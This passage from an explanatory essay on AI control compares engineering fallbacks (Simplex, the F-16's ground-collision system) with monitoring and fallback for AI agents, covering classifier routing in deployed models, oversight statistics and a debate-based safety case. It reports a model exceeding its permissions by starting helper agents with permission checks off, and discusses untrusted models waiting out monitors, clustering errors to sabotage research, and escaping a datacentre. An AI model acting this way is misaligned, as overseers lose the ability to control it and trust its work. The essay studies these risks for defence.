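If *D* is 16 metres, *A* is 2 metres per second squared and *V* is 10 metres per second, the sideways move takes four seconds. The baseline controller has to take over at a gap of 106 metres if checks happen every half second, and at 136 metres if they happen every two seconds. Checking less often forces earlier switches, including some that turn out to be unnecessary.

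### Switching back

In the original Simplex designs, the baseline controller kept control until a person re-enabled the primary one. A single alarm could therefore leave the operator without the better controller for a long time. But switching back as soon as the danger has passed may make the system flip rapidly between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and it can wear out a machine's parts.

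The Neural Simplex Architecture avoids most of this by setting a stricter condition for returning to the primary controller than for staying with it. The rover's primary controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which it can lose control at top speed. For the artificial pancreas, the decision module simulates the primary controller over the next ten steps and switches back if none would trigger another alarm.

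The architecture also retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller controls the rover. The network still outputs commands, but the rover doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts where each command would have taken the rover, and training penalises those that would have taken it outside the recoverable region.

The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which gave the network about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline controller from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million additional steps of the original training helped less. Phan and colleagues argue that retraining during use is more efficient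 because it focuses on situations the rover encounters.

The choice of training examples made a large difference in another experiment, in which networks learned to balance a pole. Networks trained on the safe actions that replaced their dangerous ones made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own dangerous actions made none. A company that retrains an AI after a fallback should therefore probably show it what it did wrong as well as the trusted model's better answer.

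An AI could learn to evade its monitor, so a company should retrain it only on cases that a careful audit has confirmed. The rover's network doesn't pose this risk because it is checked against the laws of motion, which it can't evade.

Good behaviour during the fallback is weak evidence that an untrusted model is safe, because the model could wait to misbehave until it has control again. If an alarm turns out to be false, the company can give the work back to the model at once. If the company finds that the model did harm deliberately, a person should investigate before anyone restores its permissions.

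### The F-16's automatic recovery system

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a sharp turn in an F-16 fighter jet over Arizona. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a US Air Force magazine, says the student would otherwise have died in less than four seconds.

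The human pilot is the primary controller here. The baseline controller has one manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The system uses the jet's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict where this manoeuvre would take the jet. If the predicted path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre. Engineers don't need to calculate the entire recoverable region in advance, because the system checks whether the jet can still recover by simulating the manoeuvre. The pilot gets control back once the jet is on a safe path.

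The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last:

1. Do no harm. For example, the system must not start a recovery while the jet is refuelling in the air, or if equipment that it relies on has failed.
2. Do not interfere. It must not start a recovery during a landing, and the pilot must be able to turn it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

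To define an unnecessary recovery, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, they decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed. The system therefore has only 1.5 seconds in which it can start a recovery and still prevent a crash without risking disturbing a pilot who is in full control. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying, but it gives less protection.

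By 2010, the Air Force's research laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in test flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If the tests were typical of real emergencies, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.2%. The Air Force began to use the system in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind.

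These figures come from the system's developers and don't include unnecessary or failed recoveries. They still suggest that the system is a very good fallback. Lockheed Martin's count amounts to about one save a year across a fleet of more than 600 jets, and pilots have kept the system on.

Auto GCAS protects only against the danger it was designed for, collisions with the ground. Collisions between aircraft account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, and preventing them requires a separate system.

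### What carries over to language-model agents

The most useful lesson for AI agents is to check that a fallback will work before allowing an action that might require it. For example, before an agent deletes old files, a program could restore a copy of them from the backup. If the restore fails, the deletion has to wait. Auto GCAS similarly simulates a climb while the climb is still possible.

The F-16's ranked requirements also apply to fallbacks. A fallback can annoy users, and it can also do damage itself, for example by stopping an agent halfway through an update to a live website.

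However, the F-16's rule for broken equipment doesn't suit untrusted models. If part of Auto GCAS fails, the system doesn't intervene, which makes sense because a trained pilot is normally flying the jet. If the monitor of an untrusted model fails, nobody trustworthy is in control. In a high-stakes setting, the model's actions should wait until the monitor is working again. In a low-stakes one, the company can let them continue for a while and audit them later.

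The biggest difference is that engineers can define a safe state for a rover or a jet, but companies can seldom do this for an agent. A rover's state is a few measurements, such as its speed and distance from obstacles, and physics determines what happens next. An agent's state includes the files it has changed, the messages it has sent and what people have done in response. Nobody has a formula for which of these states are recoverable. The monitor has to estimate whether an action is harmful, so the Simplex guarantee no longer holds.

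A company can still define narrow conditions that a program can check, such as having a tested backup less than an hour old or holding all payments at the bank until the end of the day. The program can then block any action that would break a condition, without judging the agent's intentions. This makes part of the agent's work recoverable in roughly the engineers' sense, but it doesn't help if the agent sends a private message to the wrong person.

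Half-finished tasks are another difficulty. Suppose an agent is moving 5,000 customer records to a new database, and an alarm stops it after 3,000. The records are now split between two databases, so halting may cause more trouble than finishing would have. The trusted model could take over, but it has to find out which records the agent moved and whether it changed any of them. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own notes, because the agent is under suspicion.

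Companies can make tasks easier to hand over by dividing them into batches that either finish completely or change nothing. If the agent moves 500 records at a time and the company keeps a copy of the data after each batch, the trusted model can resume from the last copy that passed a check, and the company loses at most the work done since that copy.

The trusted model that takes over from an agent is rarely verified the way a baseline controller is, so the company should measure beforehand how well the model does the agent's kind of work.

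### Why low stakes allow a later switch

The student's jet would have crashed if Auto GCAS had started the recovery four seconds late, but a company that stops a faulty refund AI an hour late loses no more than about $1,400. The AI takes about 14 actions an hour, with at most $100 at stake in each.

In a low-stakes setting, the deadline for switching therefore depends on how much money the company can afford to lose. If it can afford to lose $10,000 and ρ is $100, it has to switch within 100 actions, or about seven hours for a single copy of the AI. That leaves enough time to audit a sample, discuss the results and arrange a replacement. The company can also log a first suspicious action and wait for more evidence before it does anything drastic.

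The budget counts only harm that stops when the AI stops. If one action can start a chain of further losses, ρ has to include all of them.

### What a fallback costs

The expected cost of a fallback, per task, is its frequency multiplied by the loss of quality each time. Suppose the company gives every flagged task to the weaker trusted model. As in the coding example, the strong model does 90% of its tasks properly and the weak one 50%. If a task done properly is worth $30, each fallback loses 40% of $30, or $12, on average. At threshold A, 2.39% of tasks are flagged, so the expected cost is

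0.0239 × $12 ≈ $0.29 per task,

or $2,868 a month for 10,000 tasks. In return, the company prevents 40 harmful actions, which would have cost $40,000 at $1,000 each. The calculation slightly overstates the cost, because in those 40 cases the weak model's work replaces something harmful.

Asking a person about every alarm would cost $4,780 a month, so the weaker model is the cheaper fallback here. If a task were worth more than $50, asking a person would be cheaper, since the quality lost by using the weaker model would exceed the $20 cost of a review. That loss may also be larger than average if the monitor tends to flag difficult tasks. If the weaker model did only 30% of the flagged tasks properly and the strong model still did 90%, each use of the weaker model would cost $18, slightly less than a review.

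The cost also depends on how long each fallback lasts. The rover's baseline controller kept control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, each time it took over. Suppose the company's weak model does 20 tasks after every alarm, including the flagged one, before the strong model returns. The strong model does about 42 tasks between alarms, so the weak model does about a third of all the work, and the monthly cost rises from $2,868 to about $39,000. The longer fallback could prevent many more harmful actions if they come in bursts, but if they are scattered at random it prevents only about three more a month, which isn't worth the money when each does $1,000 of damage.

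Retraining reduced the rover network's unrecoverable moves by 92%, but retraining wouldn't reduce the company's fallbacks nearly as much. Even if the AI stopped taking harmful actions, the monitor would still flag 2% of its 10,000 harmless ones. Those 200 false alarms would cost $2,400 a month at $12 each, and the company could reduce that cost only with a better monitor, a higher threshold or a better fallback.

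## How are monitoring and fallback combined in deployed systems?

When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, it included a monitor and a fallback. Classifiers, small AI systems that sort text into categories, check each request, and a weaker model answers the ones they flag. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. Both companies designed these systems to stop people from misusing a model in high-stakes areas such as hacking. The systems therefore show how the mechanism works and what its drawbacks are, but not whether it can contain a misaligned model.

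### How Fable 5's fallback works

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. The model is good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to make serious cyberattacks easier and cheaper. Anthropic wanted to offer the model's other abilities to everyone, so it added classifiers to detect requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5, and the user got a notice. Anthropic considers this far better than a refusal, because a legitimate user who sets off a false alarm still gets a useful answer.

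Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, an update from September, describes a hacking filter with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activity as it works. Anything related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. If the probe sent on 5% of conversations, the language model, which costs more to run, would read only those. Claude Code's monitor is similarly divided into a fast stage and a careful one.

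When the classifiers work, the system is about as dangerous as its fallback. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so the fallback, Opus 4.8, handled the tasks and Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as it did. The Simplex architecture's safety also depends on its fallback, the baseline controller, but engineers can prove that Simplex switches in time, while a classifier may miss a dangerous request.

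A good fallback is weak at the dangerous task but strong at everything else. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to the current Fable 5.2, lists the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry but still lists Opus 4.8 for hacking. This may be because Opus 5 is itself good at hacking. In one test in the system card, it turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 131 of 250 attempts.

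After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the classifiers flag the third message of a twenty-message conversation and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers eighteen messages because of one flag. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can set off the classifiers again. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. This probably affects agents more than chatbots, because agents read more.

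Companies that build software on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request ends with a code that gives the reason, and an agent whose developer hasn't planned for this may stop halfway through a task. Some requests have no fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. Opus also has its own safety checks, which may block a request passed to it from Fable.

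Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has produced any output. Users pay for requests blocked under the biology, distillation and AI development categories, but not for those blocked under hacking. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-alarm rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. A legitimate user may still have to pay for a request blocked by mistake in those categories.

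### The cost of a broad filter

At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of these alarms were probably false, because misuse is rare. If alarms occurred in 5% of sessions and misuse in one session in 1,000, at least 49 of every 50 alarms would be false.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms on purpose. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

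The filter for biology was especially broad and sent almost every biology question to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

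The rule *pL* > *c* supports a broad filter when the possible harm is large enough. Here, *c* is what a legitimate user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, *L* is the harm that a malicious user could do with Fable's answer but not with the weaker model's, and *p* is the chance that the request leads to that harm. If *c* is $1 and *L* is $1 billion, the company should divert any request for which *p* is above one in a billion, which includes almost every question about viruses. The rule gives much less support to a broad filter if the weaker model could give a malicious user nearly the same help, because *L* is then small.

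The fallback rate also varied widely by subject around the 5% average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biologist was therefore using Opus 4.8 almost all the time. People who rarely asked about these subjects, such as novelists, might never have noticed the filter.

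Some of the people affected complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

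### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

The first change made false alarms more common. US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June. When the model returned on 1 July, it had an additional classifier that blocked one kind of hacking request more reliably. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

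In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut fallbacks in that field by about 85% in its tests. The classifier learns from examples based on written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and produced new training examples. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still triggered fallbacks, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

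If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks in biology were false alarms. But a company can also reduce fallbacks by raising the alarm threshold, which increases misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm), but it didn't publish a miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from a better monitor rather than a more permissive one.

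The September revision of the hacking filter was partly a change in what Anthropic prohibits. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Anthropic allows searches of source code because defenders usually have it, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Some requests that used to trigger alarms are now permitted, so the number of alarms would have fallen even if the classifier were no better at recognising harm.

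Reports describe this change differently. Axios reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described a 60% reduction in false positives. When most interventions are false positives, the two reductions are similar. If 900 of 1,000 interventions are false positives, removing 60% of the false positives leaves 460 interventions, a drop of 54%.

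Fable 5.2, the November version, still has strong safeguards in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead. In the rule above, vetting lowers *p* for those users. A question about a virus may be worth answering for a known vaccine laboratory even if it would be worth diverting when a stranger asks it.

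### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that did not notify users when it was triggered. If the system detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 gave a deliberately less effective reply. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

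Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do so, which would increase the imbalance of power between them.

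Anthropic apologised the next day, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. On 11 June, it revised the safeguard's description in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The restriction still applies to a narrow set of AI development tasks, but flagged requests now go openly to Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop these refusals entirely.

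Hiding a fallback keeps people who are breaking the rules from learning that the monitor has flagged them. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to violate its terms. But a hidden fallback also makes each false alarm much more harmful. If a researcher asks Fable 5 to program a new training method and gets deliberately poor code, they may conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it. If a notice told them about the fallback, they would know to use another tool.

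Secrecy also prevents correction. Anthropic asks users to report requests it has wrongly blocked and uses the reports to narrow its filters, but nobody can report a false alarm they don't know about. In a control protocol, a company might have good reason to hide an alarm from the untrusted model, but the people who rely on the work need to know which model produced it.

### OpenAI's routing

OpenAI built a comparable system for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less hacking ability. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

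| | Anthropic's Fable models | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | Hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, some AI development | Hacking |
| Fallback | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the subject | GPT-5.2 |
| What an alarm affects | One request, then the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back | Often the whole account |
| Notice to the user | Yes, after the reversal on AI development | Added to the product in stages |
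| Access for professionals | Vetting of organisations and individuals | Identity checks, or a request by the employer |

The most important difference is how users regain the stronger model after an alarm. A Fable user can return to it immediately, and the classifiers will judge the next request by the conversation it belongs to. A Codex user whose account had triggered the safeguards lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex and could regain it by joining a "trusted access" programme, which for individuals meant verifying their identity. If a Codex user makes 200 requests a week, a false alarm about one could therefore lower the quality of all 200.

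Restricting the account has an advantage when the evidence is a pattern of requests, none of which looks dangerous alone, or when an alarm is better evidence about the person than about the request. But OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, partly because it recognised that the programme wouldn't suit everyone. Anthropic looks for such patterns by keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, a rule it introduced with Fable 5. It said this would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false alarms.

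### Watching for misaligned models

Filters like these would do little against an untrusted model that plants a flaw in an ordinary program because, as in the coding example, the request is harmless. The classifiers check both requests and the model's output, so they might catch a model that started an obvious cyberattack by itself. But their developers trained them mainly on examples of people misusing a model, so they may not detect attacks at the same rate when the model is the adversary.

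Companies therefore use separate monitors to watch their own agents. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found cases in which the model exceeded its permissions, for example by starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, not counting any that the monitoring missed. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

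A monitor also can't catch errors in activity it doesn't cover. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents had gaps. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

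Gaps in coverage lower the detection rate even if the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions it checks but checks only 70% of all actions. If harmful actions are equally common among checked and unchecked actions, it catches 56% of them. If half of the harmful actions are unchecked, it catches 40%. A company that tested the monitor only on the actions it covers would measure a detection rate of 80% in both cases.

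### How closely people supervise agents

Most agents don't have a dedicated company team watching them, so their users provide much of the oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) attempts to measure how much. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The researchers had Claude classify each one because privacy rules prevented people from reading the data.

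Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can test code and often undo a change, so the low share of irreversible actions isn't surprising.

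These results suggest that many agents work in fairly low-stakes settings, but reversibility alone doesn't establish that. An email confirming a meeting is irreversible but harmless, while a faulty update to a busy website may do a lot of harm before anyone reverses it. In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions, and the separate percentages don't show how many of those were among the 20% without an apparent safeguard. It could be anywhere from zero to 8,000, and would be about 1,600 if irreversibility and the lack of a safeguard were unrelated.

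Errors in Claude's classifications are another reason for caution. The researchers checked its judgments by hand and found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so they treat their estimates of human oversight as upper limits. On the other hand, a customer may have safeguards that don't appear in the data, such as a person who reviews the agent's work later. Estimates for rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible actions as irreversible, those errors would make up about three-fifths of the 0.8% labelled irreversible. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%.

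The study has other limits too:

- It covers one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026.
- It looks at actions one at a time, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a sequence.
- Agents that take many small steps have more weight in the sample than agents that take a few large ones.
- Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests or simulations, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

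People appeared to take part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. This is a problem if complex tasks also tend to have higher stakes, because people would then be less involved when errors matter more.

For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see how users changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions individually in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

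According to Anthropic, experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This resembles the move from a high-stakes protocol to a low-stakes one. In a later test by the company, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that users who stop approving every step may not lose much protection.

But interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code required approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may have happened only because people learned to change a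 setting. Anthropic has since made its automatic monitor the default, so the same measurements might give quite different results today.

Less frequent approval increases the delay before a person reviews an agent's actions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. At one action every ten seconds, an unwatched agent takes 270 actions in 45 minutes.

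Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents, so it benefits if regulators agree, but the argument is sound for actions that a user can easily reverse. Intervening afterwards is too late for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, so a program could hold just those for approval. On the study's figures, a person would then have to review about one action in 125.

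### Loosening the checks in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which physicians check an AI's prescriptions less closely as evidence accumulates. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

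The rule of three roughly indicates how much the first two stages can establish if each patient receives one prescription, no errors are found, and the physician would recognise every error.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in 10,000 prescriptions | Chance that an AI with a 1% error rate gets this far without an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 37% |
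| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | 0.7% |

Completing the first stage without errors is therefore only modest evidence of safety. An AI that gets one prescription in 100 wrong would do so more than a third of the time. The second stage is a much stricter test, because the same AI would almost certainly make at least one error before the 500th patient. A single error wouldn't prove that the AI is unsafe, but it would raise the upper limits on its error rate to about 4.7% after 100 cases and 0.95% after 500.

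Neither stage can reveal much about rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 has a condition that makes a standard treatment dangerous, there is only about a 5% chance that such a patient will be among the first 500. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, for example if the company first advertises to young adults and then to parents of teenagers.

If a physician checks ten prescriptions a week, it takes almost a year to check another 500, and the company may well update the AI in the meantime. A sensible rule would be to return to checking every prescription for a while after a major update, or after the physician finds a serious error in a sample.

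The looser checks are reasonable mainly because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The harm from a typical wrong choice is probably a rash or a few months of ineffective treatment. Sixty such errors in 10,000 prescriptions may be acceptable, particularly if patients can report problems and change treatment. Utah also lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Some drugs for chronic conditions can do serious harm at the wrong dose or in the wrong combination, and 500 clean cases would not justify checking only a weekly sample of those prescriptions.

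## Can AI research inside a company be treated as low-stakes?

A wrong research result inside an AI company can affect every later system that relies on it, whereas a wrong acne prescription affects one patient. Suppose an AI agent tests a new monitor and reports that it catches 95% of harmful actions, when the true figure is 60%. A company with 50 harmful actions a month would expect the monitor to miss two or three of them. The monitor would actually miss 20, and the company would have no reason to look for the extra ones.

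Developers already give AI agents research tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve models' scores on alignment tests, build new tests and monitor other models' outputs. People still choose the targets and judge what the results mean, but agents may take over more of that judgement as they improve.

If AI research inside a company is low-stakes, the company can let AI agents work quickly and correct their errors later. Buhl and colleagues argue in detail for treating it as low-stakes in their 2025 safety case sketch, which lists what a developer would have to show. Much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

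### Two copies of one model

The sketch concerns a company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. The questions are technical, such as how a program that operates a computer should store what it has already read. Each would take a person about 5 to 15 working days. The company doesn't ask the model questions that involve value judgements, and it runs two copies:

- The advisory copy discusses ideas and plans with researchers. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations.
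- The research copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send in a question, and for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the model may use the computers there however it likes. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

The advisory copy can affect the world only by persuading people, and the research copy, unless it escapes, only through what leaves the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues develop the argument only for the research copy. The advisory copy would need its own argument, covering manipulation, misleading advice and researchers who rely on it too much. The company would also have to show that the two copies can't do more harm together, for example by secretly coordinating.

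Like the $100 limit in the refund company's payment software, the offline datacentre restricts the model whatever its intentions. But a company can't cap the effect of a research paper so easily, since the paper is useful only if people act on it.

### Training by debate

People can't easily judge a paper that would have taken a researcher two weeks to write, especially if the model is better at research than they are. Buhl and colleagues therefore want to train the model by debate, rewarding whichever of two copies convinces the judge.

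In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a software library the company has installed. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

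Debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because a false claim gives the opponent something to attack. People couldn't judge every debate, so a model that imitates human judges would decide most of them.

While the model is in use, the company puts every answer and action to debate and regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. It also trains a version of the model to check the final paper, runs several debates on the paper and uses it only if it passes them all.

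Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each of five debates. If the debates were independent, only one false paper in 100,000 would pass all five. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77% of the time, so a company that required all five passes would discard nearly a quarter of its sound papers. But a false paper that relies on a mistake the judge always makes will pass all five debates.

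### The four claims

To conclude that the research copy is safe, a developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. Errors at the rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

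Good play here means an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. A plateau in the model's results is some evidence that training has reached one. But training can also get stuck at a worse strategy, and Buhl and colleagues admit that they have no good evidence against this.

They connect good play with right answers by imagining a computation that goes through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. This would take too much computation to run, so a real debate follows only one path through the arguments, much as a game of Go follows one path through the possible moves. If the players are good, the winner is still whoever would have won had they explored everything.

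Even the full computation could be wrong. Researchers sometimes know from long practice that an idea is good but can't defend it step by step, so a true claim might lose the debate. A false claim might also win if a debater uses a word in two senses in different parts of an argument, because a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice.

The limit on errors during use depends on continued training, for the reasons behind the regret bound. The remaining claim is that errors at this rate are tolerable.

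### Counting bad actions

Buhl and colleagues consider three ways the research copy could do unacceptable harm: sabotaging research, sending out malicious code and escaping from the datacentre. They work through only the first. An agent could sabotage research by faking data, designing a misleading experiment or putting a false claim in the paper. A single bad action probably wouldn't be enough, because the agent would also have to get the result past the checks. They argue that sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in a run, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many.

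Suppose Z is 5 and a run has 1,000 actions. With an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly *j* errors is

C(1000, *j*) × 0.001^*j* × 0.999^(1000 − *j*),

where C(1000, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* actions out of 1,000. Adding up the chances of zero to four errors gives 99.6%, so the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. With an error rate of 0.5%, the average is five errors and the chance of at least five is about 56%. Making errors five times as common therefore makes a dangerous run about 150 times as likely.

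A company would do many runs. With 200 runs a year and an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one run has five errors is about 52%. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would need an error rate of about 0.038%.

Five random errors would rarely amount to sabotage, but Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes each error as harmful as possible. An agent that could do that would also choose when to make its errors, so it makes little sense to also assume that the errors are independent.

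### When errors come together

An error rate limits how many errors an agent makes over a long period, but not how it distributes them. Over 200 runs of 1,000 actions each, a rate of 0.1% allows 200 errors. The agent could make one error in each run, so that no run has as many as five. With the same error rate, it could also make no errors in 160 runs and five in each of the other 40, which may be enough to sabotage a fifth of the company's research.

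In general, if each run has *n* actions, the share of runs with at least Z errors can be as high as ε*n*/Z. It can't be higher, because those runs alone would then push the average above ε*n* errors per run.

| Error rate | Runs with five or more errors, if errors are independent | Runs with five or more errors, if the agent clusters them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1 in 13 million | up to 2% |
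| 0.1% | 0.4% | up to 20% |
| 0.5% | 56% | up to 100% |

The company would need an error rate of 0.005%, or one action in 20,000, to guarantee that no more than 1% of runs contain five errors, however the agent distributes its errors across runs.

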